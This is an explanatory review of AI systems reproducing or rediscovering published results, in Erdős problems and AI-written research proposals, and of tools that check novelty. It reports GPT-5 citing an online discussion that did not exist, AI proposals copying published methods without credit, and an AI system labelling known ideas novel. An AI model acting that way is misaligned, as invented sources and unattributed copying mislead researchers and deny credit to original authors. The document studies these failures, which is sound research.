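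Human searches remain useful for this reason. After GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, solved #728 in January 2026, a site user called KoishiChan looked for an earlier solution. KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to other problems that AI had apparently solved, but found none this time. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an account of the proof, acknowledges that one might still exist. Although the result appears to be new, Kevin Barreto, who helped obtain it and is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones.

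### Rediscovery or reproduction

A person who repeats a published result can say whether they had read it. It is much harder to establish whether a large language model saw the result in training, because it learned from an enormous amount of text. *Unattributed reproduction* is when an AI system repeats an idea from its training data without naming the source. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism".

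The researchers searched for the earlier solution in Aletheia's log, which records its reasoning and the pages it opened. If the solution isn't there, Aletheia probably did not copy it during the run. But the log does not cover training, which takes place before the run. Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside a model using a vast collection of documents, and the finished model has no record of which documents shaped a particular answer. The idea may also have reached the model through a textbook or forum post that repeated it.

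Problem #397 shows how little a clean log can settle. It concerns the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*, written here as C(*n*). Erdős and Graham's question was whether only finitely many products of these numbers are equal when all the values of *n* are different. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many such products. Its smallest case is:

**C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49)**

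C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), so the equation holds if C(3) × C(4) × 3.96 equals C(2) × C(6). The left side is 20 × 70 × 3.96 and the right side is 6 × 924, and both equal 5,544.

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later produced the same counterexample. The problem then turned out to be essentially a question from the 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Someone discussing that question online had called it "too easy". The two AI systems might have produced the same counterexample because each worked out the formula, which needs only school algebra, or because both learned it from a page about the test.

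In problem #1089, Erdős asked how many points in *d*-dimensional space guarantee at least *n* different distances between them, and how this number grows with *d*. In a plane, it takes four points to guarantee two distances, because three points can all be the same distance apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four cannot. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. They were looking for the largest set of points with at most *s* different distances between them. Adding one to the size of that set gives Erdős's number for *s* + 1 distances, but a search for his wording could easily miss their paper.

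Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper, but it repeatedly mentioned the sequel, which has a nearly identical title, in its log and cited it in its answer for half of the proof. Feng and colleagues class #1089 as an independent rediscovery because their definition requires it. They also think Aletheia very likely reproduced the earlier answer from its training data.

For #935, the dates and the log together rule out copying from van Doorn's comment. Van Doorn posted the construction after the cut-off date for the underlying model's training data, and Aletheia did not open the page. This doesn't show that the approach was original, since Feng and colleagues say the argument is well known to experts and about as hard as a graduate exercise.

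Researchers can also be misled when they know the field well. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they had wondered about for years. In a network of *n* points, a clique is a group of points that are all linked to one another. They wanted the smallest number of parity checks (tests of whether the number of links in a chosen set is odd or even) that together detect every clique. At first GPT-5 kept answering that it was about *n*, and at one point it cited an online discussion that did not exist. When challenged, it proved that at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. The researchers then found a set of exactly that many checks that detects every clique.

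They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper and the right theorem. Asking for the source separately takes little effort and might have saved them some embarrassment, but one success is weak evidence of how often it works. The same difficulty arises when AI-written research proposals use existing methods without credit.

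A cleaner test is to run models without internet access on problems that people solved after the training cut-off. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, tested seven AI agents on 40 problems that had remained open until 2026, excluding any that a model or a closely related one had helped to solve. No agent solved more than seven without internet access, but the best solved 27 with it, nearly always after downloading the published solution. The agents also had to write their proofs in a computer-checkable form, so some may have had the right idea and failed at that stage. Even so, the gap suggests that when an AI system with internet access solves an "open" problem, the first check should be which pages it opened.

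The result is not new whether the system rediscovered it or reproduced it, but the distinction affects who deserves credit and what we can infer from the answer about the system's ability.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves open

Many of these AI proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the stated assumptions. Lean doesn't check whether a proof is new, so it accepted the proof of #397 even though the solution had been available since 2012.

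Lean cannot serve as a catalogue of known results, because people have translated only a tiny share of the mathematical literature into it. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat correctness and originality as separate questions that need different evidence. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' unpublished research, also grades attribution separately from correctness.

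A Lean check also doesn't show whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Many of the 50 correct but irrelevant answers in the DeepMind study could presumably have passed one if the formal statement had repeated the misreading.

### Counting what AI contributed

Tao started a public wiki to record what AI has contributed to the Erdős problems. Jiang and colleagues summarise its entries up to 30 June 2026.

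| Kind of contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI working alone | 57 |
| AI solution, with earlier literature found afterwards | 24 |
| AI solution building on known literature | 37 |
| People and AI working together | 116 |
| Literature search by AI | 77 |

The table counts problems rather than proofs. Adding up the rows would not give the number of problems that AI solved, because the categories may overlap and the 77 literature searches are not AI solutions. If the top two rows don't overlap, people have found earlier work for 24 of 81 problems, or about 30%. That share will rise as people find more old papers, unless AI adds new solutions faster.

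Tallies also define "new" differently. In February 2026 Feng and colleagues listed ten new results by AI systems working alone, eight full solutions and two partial ones. They included #281 because the AI's argument was different from an earlier solution that had already been found. It would count as a new proof, but not as a problem that was still open in 2025.

*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) reports new full solutions to 126 questions from the research literature on Banach spaces, a type of infinite-dimensional space. Another 140 questions already had published answers, and published results implied the answers to 116 more, so 256 of the 382 answers (67%) were old. The AI pipeline assigned these labels itself and its literature searches were not exhaustive, so some of the 126 may be old as well.

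### Famous problems and neglected ones

AI has since solved famous open problems, so these cases don't show a limit on what it can prove. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances (#90), which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) name #146 and #183 as two more famous problems that AI has solved. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved #1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) lists further results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced in November 2026 and released in Lean.

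A forgotten solution is much less likely for well-known problems such as the unit distance conjecture. Mathematicians had published many papers on that conjecture, and a specialist who came across a solution would have recognised it. Adamczewski and Bloom relied on this when they chose 68 well-known problems, all open in August 2026, as a test for AI models. If a problem really is open, a model has no published solution to reproduce. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI (2026).

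Even a new result may contain few new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to a known method can solve a famous problem, and that experts may need a long time to recognize that this is what happened. Credit can also be disputed. Liu notes that after OpenAI released solutions to ten problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. That would matter to those researchers, but it would not make the results rediscoveries, because unpublished work isn't prior art.

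The high rates of repetition come mostly from neglected problems. Nine of Aletheia's 13 relevant answers (69%) were old, but those nine are only 1.3% of the 700 problems it attempted. The 13 are not a typical sample, because the problems Aletheia could answer were mostly easy. Somebody is more likely to have solved an easy problem in passing, and less likely to have thought the solution worth announcing. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult.

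People also searched for precedents far harder than they do for most journal articles, which rarely have a team of specialists, a public forum and a volunteer like KoishiChan all looking for an earlier version. The same effort might turn up more repetitions in ordinary papers than anyone has noticed. Feng and colleagues say that human results are very rarely redundant in this way, but they base this on their experience, not on a count.

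These findings are compatible with Clancy's view that important ideas recur more often than ordinary ones. When several people are working on an important problem, they usually hear about each other's results quickly. Someone who solves an obscure problem may have no competitors, and the solution can sit in a remark for 40 years before anybody needs it. A mathematician who finds a quick answer to a neglected question should therefore give the 69% figure more weight than one who has settled a famous conjecture.

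## Research proposals written by AI that repeated published work

A research proposal is harder to check against earlier work than the answer to a math problem, because it has no exact statement to look up. In 2024, specialists rated a set of AI-written proposals as more novel than proposals by human researchers. In 2025, other specialists searched for the sources of similar AI-written documents and found that about a quarter largely repeated published methods.

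### AI ideas rated as more novel

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) studied proposals in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They limited the proposals to new ways of prompting language models, which a researcher can test without much computing power.

For the 2024 study "Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?", Chenglei Si and colleagues paid 49 NLP researchers to write one proposal each within ten days. Their AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieved up to 120 papers on a topic and wrote 4,000 short ideas. It removed near-duplicates, which left about 200, then expanded those into full proposals and ranked them. A third group consisted of the best AI proposals, chosen by hand by Si.

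A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, so that reviewers could not tell its origin from the writing. The team recruited 79 reviewers, who wrote 298 reviews and scored each proposal from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human | AI | AI, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
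| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

A novelty score of 5 meant that an idea differed from existing ones but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough. The AI proposals scored higher on novelty, and the difference was statistically significant whether the team compared reviews, proposals or reviewers.

The human writers may not have offered their best work. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their submitted idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Agreement among the reviewers was also low. When the team split them into two halves, the two halves agreed 56% of the time on which proposals ranked near the top or bottom, compared with 50% expected by chance.

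### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from the first study. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers about their results. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing whether the ideas had come from humans or AI.

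| Average score | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on both measures. Afterwards, the human ideas scored slightly higher, but with so few projects the difference could be due to chance.

The fall in novelty scores is odd, because carrying out an idea does not change whether somebody has already published it. The second group of reviewers read a whole paper and spent about 52 minutes on each review, compared with 32 in the first study, so they may have recognised more earlier work. They may also have marked down the novelty of projects with disappointing results. Liu and Zhai found a close link between novelty scores and overall quality at conferences, and the same could be true here. Neither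 study asked reviewers to trace where an idea came from, so the scores do not show how much either explanation contributed.

### Thirteen experts look for sources

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts a total of 50 AI-written research documents and told them to identify similarities with existing work. The experts rated the similarity on a five-point scale.

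| Score | Similarity to earlier work |
|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step for step |
| 4 | Much of the method combines parts of two or three earlier papers |
| 3 | The document clearly resembles earlier papers but does not match any exactly |
| 2 | The document slightly resembles earlier papers |
| 1 | The document is completely new |

Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the source papers' authors, who overturned some of the experts' scores. These authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including the unverified claims would raise the share to 36%. Gupta and Pruthi add that another 32% of the documents partly overlapped with earlier work and only a small fraction were completely original. The copied documents did not credit their sources.

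With 50 documents, the 95% confidence interval for the 24% runs from about 13% to 38%. The check with source authors could only lower the count, because it covered only papers that the experts had found. Source authors may be quick to see their own work in somebody else's, but they rejected some of the claimed matches.

Gupta and Pruthi describe the overlap with published work as plagiarism. But overlap does not show whether the model reproduced the earlier work or rediscovered it, which is also true of AI answers to Erdős problems.

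### A one-to-one match

Si and colleagues had printed one of the copied proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", as an example. It describes a way to estimate how much to trust a language model's answer. Gupta and Pruthi matched it to *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023).

| Step | AI proposal | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get several solutions to the same problem from the model | Get several answers to the same question from the model |
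| 2 | Judge how well each pair of solutions support each other | Calculate how similar each pair of answers is |
| 3 | Draw a "resonance graph", with solutions as points and support as links | Draw a graph, with answers as points and similarity as links |
| 4 | Calculate a "resonance score" from the structure of the graph | Calculate uncertainty from the structure of the graph |
| 5 | Convert the score into a calibrated estimate of uncertainty | Give results for calibrated confidence measures in an appendix |

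One of the measures that Lin and colleagues propose for the fourth step is:

**U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)**

The λₖ are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarity scores, and they show how the answers cluster. If every pair of answers either matches completely or not at all, *U* is the number of different answers.

This formula also works on the AI proposal's own example, a problem about how far a train travels in 2.5 hours at 60 miles per hour. Three solutions all give 150 miles, so the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 1, and *U* = 1, which means there is one answer and little reason for doubt. If one solution had given 120 miles, the eigenvalues would have been 0, 0 and 1, and *U* would have been 2. The AI proposal gives the three matching solutions a resonance score of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05.

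The AI proposal has the language model itself compare the solutions, including their reasoning, while Lin and colleagues used word overlap or a smaller model. It also suggests a different way of scoring the graph. A generous reader could call the proposal a variation on the earlier method, but every step has a counterpart in that method.

Three of Si and colleagues' reviewers each gave this proposal 6 out of 10 for novelty. One reported that they "couldn't find" earlier work with exactly the same idea, and said the new part was using a graph to estimate uncertainty. Lin and colleagues had made that part public a year earlier. All three reviewers named related research, so they knew the area but not Lin and colleagues' paper.

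Differences in vocabulary may have contributed, since nobody searching for "resonance" would find the earlier method. But both documents have "uncertainty quantification" in their titles, so a search for that phrase would probably have returned the earlier paper among many others. The reviewer would still have had to open it and recognise the method.

### Asking whether an idea is new or where it came from

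Si and colleagues encouraged their reviewers to search online, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new. But searching was optional, and novelty was one of five scores in a review that took about half an hour. Reviewers also had instructions to name similar work if they gave a low novelty score, but not if they gave a high one. A reviewer could therefore give an idea a 6 for novelty after a ten-minute search that found nothing.

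Gupta and Pruthi gave their experts a different task, in which an expert who found no source might not have looked hard enough. Equally competent people could easily miss a source under the earlier instructions and find it under Gupta and Pruthi's.

The resonance proposal is good evidence for this because readers in both studies assessed the same text, but it is only one document, and the readers were different people. The other documents differed between the studies, as did some of the AI systems, so the gap between a high average novelty score and a 24% copying rate doesn't measure the effect of the instructions.

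The two results may not conflict. If a quarter of the AI proposals were copies that reviewers scored 3, and the rest were original enough to score 6.5, the average would be 5.6, almost exactly what Si and colleagues found. Their reviewers could therefore have recognised every copy and still produced that average. The scores for the resonance proposal show that they missed at least one copy, but not how many others they missed.

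Telling people to look for similarities could also make them report weak ones. Gupta and Pruthi guarded against this by checking with the source papers' authors. Without that check, their estimate would have been 50% higher.

Neither team isolated the effect of the instructions. To do so, researchers would have to randomly split similar experts into two groups, give both the same documents and the same amount of time, and ask one group to score novelty and the other to find the source. Some documents should copy a known paper, so that the researchers can count the copies each group missed.

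### What the automatic checks let through

The copied documents had also passed the AI systems' own checks for originality. In a separate experiment, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model write proposals that copied known papers, and found that automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate at catching them. This is a fairer test of a detector than the 50 documents, because it is known in advance which papers were copied.

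Si and colleagues' system checked each full proposal for duplication by retrieving the ten most relevant papers and asking the model whether any of them was equivalent. This check and a separate one for feasibility together removed about 1% of the proposals. If 24% of the remaining proposals were copies, the system caught at most one copy in 25. The true figure could differ, because Gupta and Pruthi's 24% comes from a mixed set of documents.

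Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, examined a similar check more closely. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana announced in 2024, proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. To decide whether an idea is new, it searches the Semantic Scholar database by keyword, reading up to ten results per search and repeating this up to ten times. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel.

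Beel and colleagues ran the AI Scientist with GPT-4o and asked it for ways to reduce the energy that recommendation software uses. It proposed ten ideas, and the team supplied two of their own as starting points. The system labelled all 12 novel, but at least four were already known, including micro-batching, a standard technique that splits training data into smaller pieces.

One of the ideas supplied to the AI Scientist was e-fold cross-validation, a way to test a model with less computation. Semantic Scholar already contained papers on it under that exact name, but the system missed them when it checked the idea, then wrote a manuscript without citing them. Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on keyword matching, but that should have been enough to find these papers. The system must have searched for the wrong words or failed to recognise what it found.

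The team tested only one topic, and the system had rejected a few ideas in earlier trials, so it does not approve every idea. Some of the known techniques may also have been new to recommendation software. Even so, a user had little reason to trust the "novel" label. The manuscripts also cited little earlier work, with a median of five references each. Developers have since built more capable tools for assessing novelty.

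### Newer research agents

Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the version of GPT-4o that Beel and colleagues used both date from 2024, and Gupta and Pruthi published their results in February 2025. Current models search the literature much better. GPT-5, for example, found old solutions to Erdős problems. The 24% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often AI systems copy in late 2026. The reviewers' failure to recognise the resonance proposal is less dated because it concerns people.

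In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) compared five newer ways of generating proposals. Six experts each rated five proposals for novelty on a scale from 0 to 5. A method in which the model repeatedly criticised and revised its own draft averaged 2.17. Methods based on Google's Co-Scientist and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 4.17.

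Saraogi and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate methods copy less. Their evidence is weak because they asked only how novel the proposals seemed and did not search for sources. Reviewers also thought the resonance proposal was reasonably novel. Each method received six ratings, so a single lenient expert could noticeably change its average.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents to work on topics in optimisation and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review in the same time. The researchers found no major scientific error in what they checked, but they do not know how much of the output is new. They estimate that a full review would take months. If agents keep producing results faster than people can check them, repetitions will be easier to miss even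 if they become rarer.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the spread of AI ideas with that of ideas in human papers, which does not show whether a particular idea is a copy. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which teams built software to find the sources of AI-generated plagiarism. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) describes a system that records which parts of the literature each of its ideas builds on. Such a record would have made the resonance proposal much easier to check, if the system had retrieved the right paper rather than reproduced its method from training data. The developers warn that the record does not replace a literature review.

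None of these projects repeated Gupta and Pruthi's experiment with newer systems, so whether the copying rate has fallen remains unknown.

### The missing human baseline

Gupta and Pruthi's study shows that some AI-written documents copied published methods. It cannot show that AI systems do this more often than people, because the experts were not asked to search for the sources of any human-written proposals. In response to the criticism, Sakana's team similarly argued that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors.

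Some human proposals probably repeat published work too. Si and colleagues' reviewers described the human proposals as more grounded in existing research but often less innovative. They thought one was very close to an established method called program-of-thought, writing that "the only difference is that there is an additional step". An expert might well have given that proposal a 4 or 5 on Gupta and Pruthi's similarity scale.

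Researchers who borrow a method often name it, which lets readers see what the proposal adds. A fair comparison would need to score similarity and attribution separately. Otherwise, an extension that credits the earlier method would count the same as an unacknowledged copy.

A comparison of human and AI proposals would also need more documents. If 10% of human proposals closely matched earlier work, compared with 24% of AI proposals, researchers would need about 110 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Si and colleagues' 49 human proposals could supply almost half of the human group. They are already in the same format and style as the AI proposals, so experts could search for the sources of both without knowing which ones AI had written.

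## AI tools that check whether a paper is new

The novelty checks that passed copied proposals in 2024 were small parts of systems built to generate ideas. Developers have since built tools mainly to compare a paper with earlier work. *NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) describes one in enough detail to trace how it handles an earlier paper and where it could miss it.

### From the paper to the verdict

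NoveltyScope first picks out at most two contributions that the authors claim in the abstract, introduction and conclusion. A similar tool, described in *OpenNovelty* (2026), picks out up to three. If the repeated result is a fourth claim, or a step in a proof that the authors did not present as a contribution, neither tool looks for it.

Next, a language model writes search queries for each claim. NoveltyScope tells the model to use general technical terms instead of names the authors invented, and to write several phrasings. This should reduce vocabulary mismatch, just as leaving "glucose" out of the search might have helped Tai.

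NoveltyScope runs each query in two ways. One ranks papers by the words they share with the query, and the other by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Both use only titles and abstracts, so the tool can miss a method that appears only in the body of a paper. It would probably miss Pommerenke's answer to an Erdős problem, which appears in a short comment between two theorems. It also can't find anything outside its fixed collection of 1,167 papers.

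The tool then merges the two rankings. For a single query, each paper's score is:

**1/(60 + rank by words) + 1/(60 + rank by meaning)**

An earlier paper that describes the same idea in different words might rank first by meaning but 100th by wording. Its combined score would be 1/61 + 1/160, or 0.0226. A less relevant paper that ranks 20th on both lists would score 2/80, or 0.0250, and rank above it. If the tool keeps only the top few candidates, it can drop the earlier paper.

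A language model compares each remaining candidate with the claim, using the full text where available. To mark a candidate as refuting the claim, the model must quote matching passages from both papers, and the tool checks that the quotations are real. The model may still miss the same idea in an unfamiliar form.

Finally, one model generates arguments that the paper is old, and another generates arguments that it is new. A third gives a score from 1 to 5, and a fourth can send the score back once for re-evaluation. None of these models can search again, so they can't recover a paper that the tool lost in an earlier step.

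These losses compound. If each of the five steps before the verdict had a 90% chance of keeping the decisive paper, that paper would reach the verdict only 59% of the time.

### The arithmetic in PRISM

*PRISM* applies similar steps to reviews. It extracts each statement a reviewer made about novelty, searches Semantic Scholar for related papers and has a language model compare the statement with each paper.

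The match score *s* measures how well a retrieved paper supports the reviewer's statement, not how similar two papers are. It is a whole number from −2 to +2. A score of +2 means the paper supports the statement, +1 means the statement goes too far, and 0 means the statement is too vague to check. A score of −1 means the reviewer missed closely related work, and −2 means the paper contradicts the statement or does not support it.

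A statement's score is the average for its three most relevant papers, weighted by their relevance *r*:

**S = (r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + r₃s₃) / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)**

With relevances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and match scores of +2, 0 and +1, the weighted average is (1.8 + 0 + 0.5)/2.0 = 1.15. If full support counted as 1 instead of 2, the match scores would be 1, 0 and 0.5, and the average would be 0.575.

Averaging can hide a decisive precedent, as it can when conferences combine reviewers' scores. Suppose a reviewer calls a paper new, but the most relevant of the three retrieved papers contains the whole idea and scores −2, while the other two score +2. With relevance weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the average is (−1.8 + 1.2 + 1.0)/2.0 = 0.2, so the reviewer's statement is rated slightly supported even though it is wrong.

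*PRISM* includes a worked example with a similar problem. One reviewer called a paper's techniques well known and another called them novel, yet both statements scored 0.67 against the same three papers. One of the three was about an unrelated subject and lowered both reviewers' scores.

Researchers who audited the pipeline found that the search was its weakest part. It retrieved 34% of the works reviewers cited, and the auditors judged the evidence sufficient for only 17% of statements. In 56–70% of reviews, the search also returned the paper under review. The developers therefore warn that a high score shows only that a statement fits the retrieved literature.

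### Tests of agreement with reviewers

To find out whether a novelty checker works, developers need papers for which they already know the right answer. Many use reviewers' opinions.

*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference, together with their reviews. It tested 11 general models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and eight models trained on peer reviews. It gave each model the sentences in which a paper's authors described what was new, and asked for positive, neutral and negative comments.

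| Measure | What it compares | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (1 to 5) | The model's comments with the authors' description | 3.70 |
| Coverage (0 to 1) | The model's points with the reviewers' points | 0.27 |
| Correctness (0 to 1) | The mix of positive, neutral and negative comments with the reviewers' mix | 0.72 |
| Clarity (0 to 1) | Keywords, sentence length and fluency | 0.67 |

The best model produced about a quarter of the points that human reviewers had made. GPT-4o had the highest relevance score. Human reviewers scored lower, at 2.79, because they tended to draw on their own knowledge instead of restating the paper's introduction.

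"Correctness" is a misleading name for a score that compares only the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments made by the reviewers and the model. The score is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between those proportions. If reviewers' comments were 60% positive, 20% neutral and 20% negative, and the model's were 80%, 10% and 10%, the model would score 0.8. It could score a perfect 1 by matching the proportions while commenting on entirely different things. None of the four measures requires the model to find an earlier paper.

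Tian and Liang tested NoveltyScope on 50 papers, ten from each of five novelty grades. The grades came from a benchmark in *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which pairs 1,381 research ideas with scores from ICLR reviewers.

| Grading method | Average error, in grades |
|---|---|
| Similarity to earlier papers, without a language model | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one model | 1.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, four roles | 1.26 |
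| Qwen3, one model | 1.22 |
| Qwen3, four roles | 1.16 |

The error was lower with four roles, but Tian and Liang also changed the instructions, so the roles may not be the reason. More seriously, giving every paper a 3 would have produced an average error of 1.2, and only one of the five methods did better, by a margin that could easily be chance in a sample of 50. Random grading would have an expected error of 1.6, slightly lower than the similarity method's.

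Language models tend to give novelty grades near the middle of the scale. *Is this Idea Novel?* found that they mostly gave 3s and 4s, and *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found the same with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Grading this way keeps the average error low, so a test that reports only that figure overstates the models' skill.

Old papers can also distort these checks because the models may already know them. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, gave ideas from the same benchmark to six current systems. The systems labelled 58% of the ideas reviewers had rated most novel as already studied, compared with 28% of the least novel, probably because the models had memorised the papers. In a separate check without any search, they showed signs of recognising 72% of the most novel ideas and 33% of the least novel.

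Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, avoided most of this problem by using ICLR 2026 submissions, which were too recent for the six models they tested. They kept only papers whose reviewers agreed about originality. Some models changed more than half of their verdicts on pairs of ideas when told that reviewers had found one idea in each pair novel and the other not. Removing a warning against trivial contributions raised GPT-5.4's score by 10 points out of 100 but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost 7. Giving the models five related abstracts helped little, and two tools built to check novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary model with a plain prompt.

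Sternlicht and colleagues also required their "novel" papers to have top ratings and the others to have very low ones, so their accuracy figures partly reflect the papers' general quality, not just their novelty. The instability is a sign of error however the papers were labelled, because opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

### Tests with planted precedents

Researchers can test a tool without relying on reviewers' opinions by planting a matching earlier work among the papers it searches and checking whether it detects the match. Liu and Zhai controlled which earlier papers each tool could search, and added either an exact copy or a paraphrase of the paper under test.

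| Tool | Noticed exact copy | Noticed paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenNovelty | 100% | 96–100% |
| Distance to the nearest paper, using embeddings | 100% | 99% |
| AutoResearchClaw's word-matching check | 100% | 60% |
| NovaScore, which compares individual claims | 73% | 49% |
| The AI Scientist's check | 70% | 73% |
| RAG-Novelty | 28% | 26% |

To pass, OpenNovelty had to name the planted paper as a reason for denying novelty. The other tools passed if their novelty score fell. A score that moved at random would fall about half the time, so The AI Scientist's 70% is less impressive than it looks. RAG-Novelty passed less than half the time because its score often did not change.

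Liu and Zhai also scattered a paper's claims across several earlier papers. OpenNovelty caught 76–78% of these cases and raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers. Liu and Zhai tested it on only 100 papers from two fields because of the cost.

RAG-Novelty best illustrates why the standard used to judge these tools matters. Of the tools that Liu and Zhai compared with reviewers' novelty scores, it agreed with the reviewers by far the most, yet it usually failed to react to a word-for-word copy.

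But planted copies are easier to find than real precedents. The tools searched collections of one or two thousand papers on the right topic, and a paraphrase follows the original closely. Liu and Zhai also collected 197 cases in which a reviewer had named an earlier paper to dispute a submission's novelty. When they added the named paper to the collection, the nearest-paper method's result changed in only 25% of cases, because another paper was usually closer. NovaScore's novelty score rose as often as it fell. Liu and Zhai did not run OpenNovelty on these cases.

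Zyskind planted precedents differently, starting with 40 questions that published papers had answered. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported every question as already studied when the answering paper was among the four supplied. When Zyskind replaced that paper with another on the same topic, Astra called 42% of the questions open. Claude Sonnet 5.5 called 15% open, perhaps because it remembered more of the missing papers. Current models seem very good at recognising a precedent they are given, so finding it is now probably the harder part.

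### Loose resemblance taken as prior art

Tests with planted precedents mostly measure how often a tool misses earlier work. To study false alarms, Zyskind wrote 40 questions based on highly rated papers from the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, all of them papers that appeared after the models were trained. Each system could search for earlier work but could not see the paper that answered the question.

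Zyskind asked each system whether anyone had already studied the question, first in ordinary language and then separately as a yes-or-no question. Astra correctly answered "no" to 98% of the yes-or-no questions, but it plainly said that the question was open in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In most of the others, it acknowledged that the question was open but said that most of the research had already been done in earlier papers. All six systems did better on the yes-or-no questions, by 30 to 90 percentage points.

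In 43 cases, the systems described a cited paper as answering the question or differing from it in only one main part. Thirty-four of these descriptions were wrong because the paper differed in several main parts. When Zyskind asked the systems to check the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions.

The closest paper seems to cause much of the hedging. In a test with specially constructed open questions, Zyskind replaced that paper with one that shared only the topic, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. Assembling the answer from the yes-or-no judgment and the separate paper checks also helped, raising Astra's share of plainly "open" answers from 8% to 95%.

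AI models did most of the grading in this study. The evidence that the 40 questions were new comes mainly from peer review, so a few of the hedged answers may have been right. It is also uncertain how people would respond to the answers. AI models playing researchers recommended explaining what the project added after 84% of the unclear answers and 23% of the clear ones, but almost never recommended dropping the project. That advice might help a real author.

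### Invented and misread references

There is less evidence on how often novelty checkers invent references. None of the test results above includes a rate, so claims about the risk rest mostly on argument. A tool like NoveltyScope that selects papers from a fixed collection should not cite a paper that doesn't exist, and Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references in GPT-5's search for solutions to Erdős problems.

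Misreading is harder to prevent, because an accurate quotation may not support the conclusion drawn from it. NoveltyScope's sample report is about HiCLIP, a method for matching images with text. The tool correctly quoted an earlier paper, Tree Transformer, that used a similar mechanism for language. Tian and Liang point out that the quotation covers only one component of HiCLIP and does not refute the claim to have combined that component with images.

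In patent terms, finding an idea's components in different papers raises a question of obviousness rather than novelty. A tool that does this can easily skip justifying the combination.

### Deference to the author

Tools that start from the authors' own claims may also accept the authors' opinion that those claims are new. In *PRISM*'s comparison, an AI reviewer called SEA described the contribution as novel in 83% of its statements about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers. The figure was 41% for DeepReview, the only AI reviewer in the comparison that searched the literature.

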